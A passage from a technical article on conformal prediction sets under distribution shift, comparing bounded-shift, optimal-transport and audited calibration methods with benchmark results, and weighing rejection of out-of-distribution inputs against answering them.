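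The loss is greatest when part of the data must be used to train a model. Zhou and colleagues use half of their labelled data to learn which inputs are hard and the other half to calibrate. In their simulation with five classes, a tenth of the inputs were hard because their labels were random. One version of the method covered 56% of these inputs with 200 labelled examples, 69% with 500, 85% with 1,000 and 92% with 2,000, against a target of 90%. With 200 examples, the training half contains only about ten hard inputs.

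### Familiar labels under new conditions

So far, we have assumed that the prediction set for every accepted OOD input misses the true label. That is too pessimistic when the true label is among the classes the model can predict and only the conditions have changed, as when a camera moves to a room with different lighting. Researchers disagree about whether such inputs should count as OOD. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, includes one test where images with a changed appearance are OOD and another where they are in-distribution and only new classes are OOD.

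These shifts can pass a detector and still ruin the coverage of the sets. In the kidney study, coverage fell below 25% on the second group of patients. But a shift can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicts the paths of vehicles. With thresholds from slow traffic and a 90% target, coverage was 89.7% in slow traffic and 99.8% in fast traffic, because vehicles on motorways follow straighter paths. A detector that flagged the fast vehicles would have withheld predictions that were almost all correct.

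The same paper reports coverage close to 90% for pedestrians in scenes absent from training. This is weaker evidence that coverage survives a shift, because the calibration data came from each new scene, so the shift affected only the model and not the conformal step. Recalibrating on data from the new conditions restores average coverage whenever such data exist.

If $c'$ is the coverage for accepted OOD inputs, the right share becomes

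$$G = \frac{c\,(1-\pi)(1-f) + c'\,\pi(1-d)}{(1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi(1-d)}.$$

Flagging works by raising $d$. The alternative is to raise $c'$, and three methods attempt this with different kinds of data.

### Sets that allow for a bounded shift

Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, use labelled data from several sources, such as several hospitals, and none from the new one. They assume that the new distribution lies within a distance $\rho$ of some mixture of the sources. With total variation as the distance, the proof takes one line. Let $F_{\min}(t)$ be the lowest coverage that a threshold $t$ gives on any source. Every mixture then has coverage of at least $F_{\min}(t)$, and moving a distance $\rho$ away can lower it by at most $\rho$, so

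$$P_{\text{new}}(s \le t) \ge F_{\min}(t) - \rho.$$

Choosing $t$ so that $F_{\min}(t) = 1-\alpha+\rho$ gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. For 90% coverage and $\rho = 0.05$, each source needs at least 95% coverage.

The method can tolerate only small shifts, because the sets must contain every label once $\rho$ reaches $\alpha$. Finite samples lower this limit. With two sources of 1,000 examples each, the paper's correction raises the required level from 90% to about 96.2% even when $\rho = 0$, so $\rho$ can be at most about 0.038. By comparison, shifting a normal distribution by half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.20.

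In simulations, ordinary prediction sets fell short of their target coverage and the corrected sets met it. Zou and Liu didn't test the method on real data because they don't know how to set $\rho$ for existing datasets. Users face the same problem, which is serious because the guarantee depends entirely on $\rho$.

### Optimal-transport corrections from unlabelled inputs

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, replace the assumed distance with unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. Let $F_P$ and $F_Q$ be the shares of true-label scores below a given value in the old and new conditions, and let $p$ be the density of the old scores. A threshold $t$ has coverage $F_P(t)$ in the old conditions and $F_Q(t)$ in the new ones. Averaged over all target levels, the gap between them is

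$$\int p(t)\,\big|F_P(t) - F_Q(t)\big|\,dt,$$

if we ignore the randomness of the calibration set. This is closely related to the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other, which is a central quantity in the theory of optimal transport.

$F_Q$ can't be computed without labels. But the classifier scores every possible label of a new input, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these. The method uses these extremes to bound the gap, then weights the calibration examples to make the bound as small as possible. A second version replaces the extremes with the scores of randomly drawn labels. One draw follows the classifier's own probabilities, as if they were correct, and the other treats all labels as equally likely, as if those probabilities carried no information. The distribution of the true labels' scores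 isn't guaranteed to lie between the two resulting distributions, but it did in most of the tests.

The table shows results for a 90% target, with 300 labelled calibration examples and 300 unlabelled new inputs. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, fog and similar damage. Each cell gives the coverage and the average number of labels per set.

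| Data | No correction | Extreme scores | Random labels | Calibrated with labels from the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6%, 24 | 85.2%, 38 | 88.2%, 46 | 90.0%, 52 |
| ImageNet-C, mildest damage | 78.7%, 3 | 92.7%, 18 | 94.8%, 29 | 89.8%, 11 |
| ImageNet-C, worst damage | 29.8%, 3 | 74.7%, 151 | 84.0%, 266 | 89.7%, 339 |

The correction recovers most of the lost coverage, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level. The bound applies to an average over all coverage targets, so it could be small even when the gap at 90% is large. Under mild damage, the method exceeds its coverage target and returns larger sets than necessary. Correia and Louizos warn that it can do worse than no correction when there is little or no shift, and advise checking for a shift first. A detector that compares batches of new inputs with the calibration data could perform this check.

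When the pictures are most damaged, prediction sets need 339 of the 1,000 labels even with perfect calibration. The classifier can no longer identify most of the pictures, and reweighting the calibration data doesn't change how it ranks the labels.

### Audited conformal prediction

Zhou and colleagues' method, published in June 2026, requires labelled examples from the new conditions but assumes nothing about the kind of shift. It keeps the old classifier and trains a small second model, the audit model, to predict when the classifier is right.

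1. Label a sample of inputs from the new conditions and split it into two halves.
2. In the first half, record whether the classifier's top label is right for each input. Train the audit model to estimate this probability, $\hat r(x)$. It can use the input itself, the classifier's probabilities and OOD scores such as the distance to the training data.
3. Replace the classifier's probabilities. The top label gets $\hat r(x)$, and the other labels share $1-\hat r(x)$ according to the mistakes that the classifier made in the first half.
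4. Calibrate ordinary prediction sets with these new probabilities on the second half.

The rank proof applies to step 4, so average coverage in the new conditions is at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the audit model is. Ordinary sets calibrated on the same sample also have this guarantee. The audit model is meant to improve coverage on inputs the classifier handles badly.

A second version keeps the original scores and calibrates by group, with groups such as "$\hat r(x)$ is at most 0.7" and "$\hat r(x)$ is above 0.7". It guarantees coverage for each group as the audit model defines it. For groups based on the true probability of being right, the guarantee weakens to

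$$1 - \alpha - (1+\alpha)\,\frac{P(\text{wrong group})}{P(\text{group})}.$$

If 10% of inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group, a 90% coverage target guarantees only 68% coverage for the unreliable inputs.

In the main test, the classifier had to detect tumours in tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset. It trained on images from one hospital, and a tenth of the new images came from another. The table also includes the CIFAR-10 test with low-contrast images. It shows results for the images on which the classifier was least reliable, with 2,000 labelled examples and a 90% target.

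| Method | Camelyon17: coverage | Labels per set, of 2 | CIFAR-10: coverage | Labels per set, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | 24% | 1.1 | 46% | 3.5 |
| Ordinary sets with a retrained classifier | 91% | 1.2 | 81% | 6.7 |
| Audited probabilities | 90% | 1.3 | 89% | 8.3 |
| Audited groups | 88% | 1.9 | 80% | 7.3 |

All four methods covered about 90% of images overall, so average coverage would not have revealed the failure of the ordinary sets.

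Audited probabilities work so well on the tissue images because there are only two labels. The classifier is right about only one in seven of the least reliable images, so when the audit model flags such an image, the other label is probably correct. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so ruling out the top one still leaves nine candidates, which is why the prediction sets there contain most of the labels.

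Retraining did as well as auditing on the least reliable tissue images, but its prediction sets were larger overall, averaging 1.13 labels compared with 1.03. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 5.6 labels compared with 3.5. Auditing works better when there are too few new labels to train a good classifier but enough to learn where the old one fails.

### Rejecting or answering shifted inputs

The case for answering OOD inputs instead of flagging them is strongest when a correction works and the sets stay small. In the earlier example, suppose the 200 OOD inputs are pictures of familiar animals under new lighting, and a correction raises their coverage to 89%. Answering all 1,000 inputs then gives 898 right sets, while flagging at a 5% false flag rate gives 748. Rejecting inputs also doesn't improve the classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a detector can succeed by abstaining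 even if the predictor never learned the task in the new conditions. If a hospital uses a different scanner, its patients' scans could be rejected indefinitely.

The first reason to reject unfamiliar pictures is that the corrections require information the user may not have. A user who has just moved the camera has no labels from the new room, no reliable value for $\rho$ and perhaps only a handful of unlabelled pictures. Until that changes, coverage on the new pictures is unknown. If it were 24%, as for the least reliable tissue images, answering everything would give 768 right sets and 232 wrong ones, compared with 701 right and 131 wrong after flagging. The extra wrong sets matter because a wrong diagnosis usually does more harm than a referral to a doctor.

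Large prediction sets are another reason to reject an input. In the simulation with random labels, 90% coverage on the hard inputs requires sets that contain, on average, at least 4.5 of the five labels. Such a set is formally correct but gives the user almost no information, whereas flagging the input would at least send it to someone who can examine it.

If people label a random sample of the flagged inputs, the user can also calibrate prediction sets for future flagged inputs from the same source, and the rank proof applies to those sets. The sample also shows roughly what share of flagged inputs have labels outside the known list. If 60 of 300 sampled pictures show octopuses, and "octopus" is not a known label, sets of known labels can cover at most about 80% of that stream. Calibrating for 90% coverage would then return every known label for every picture.
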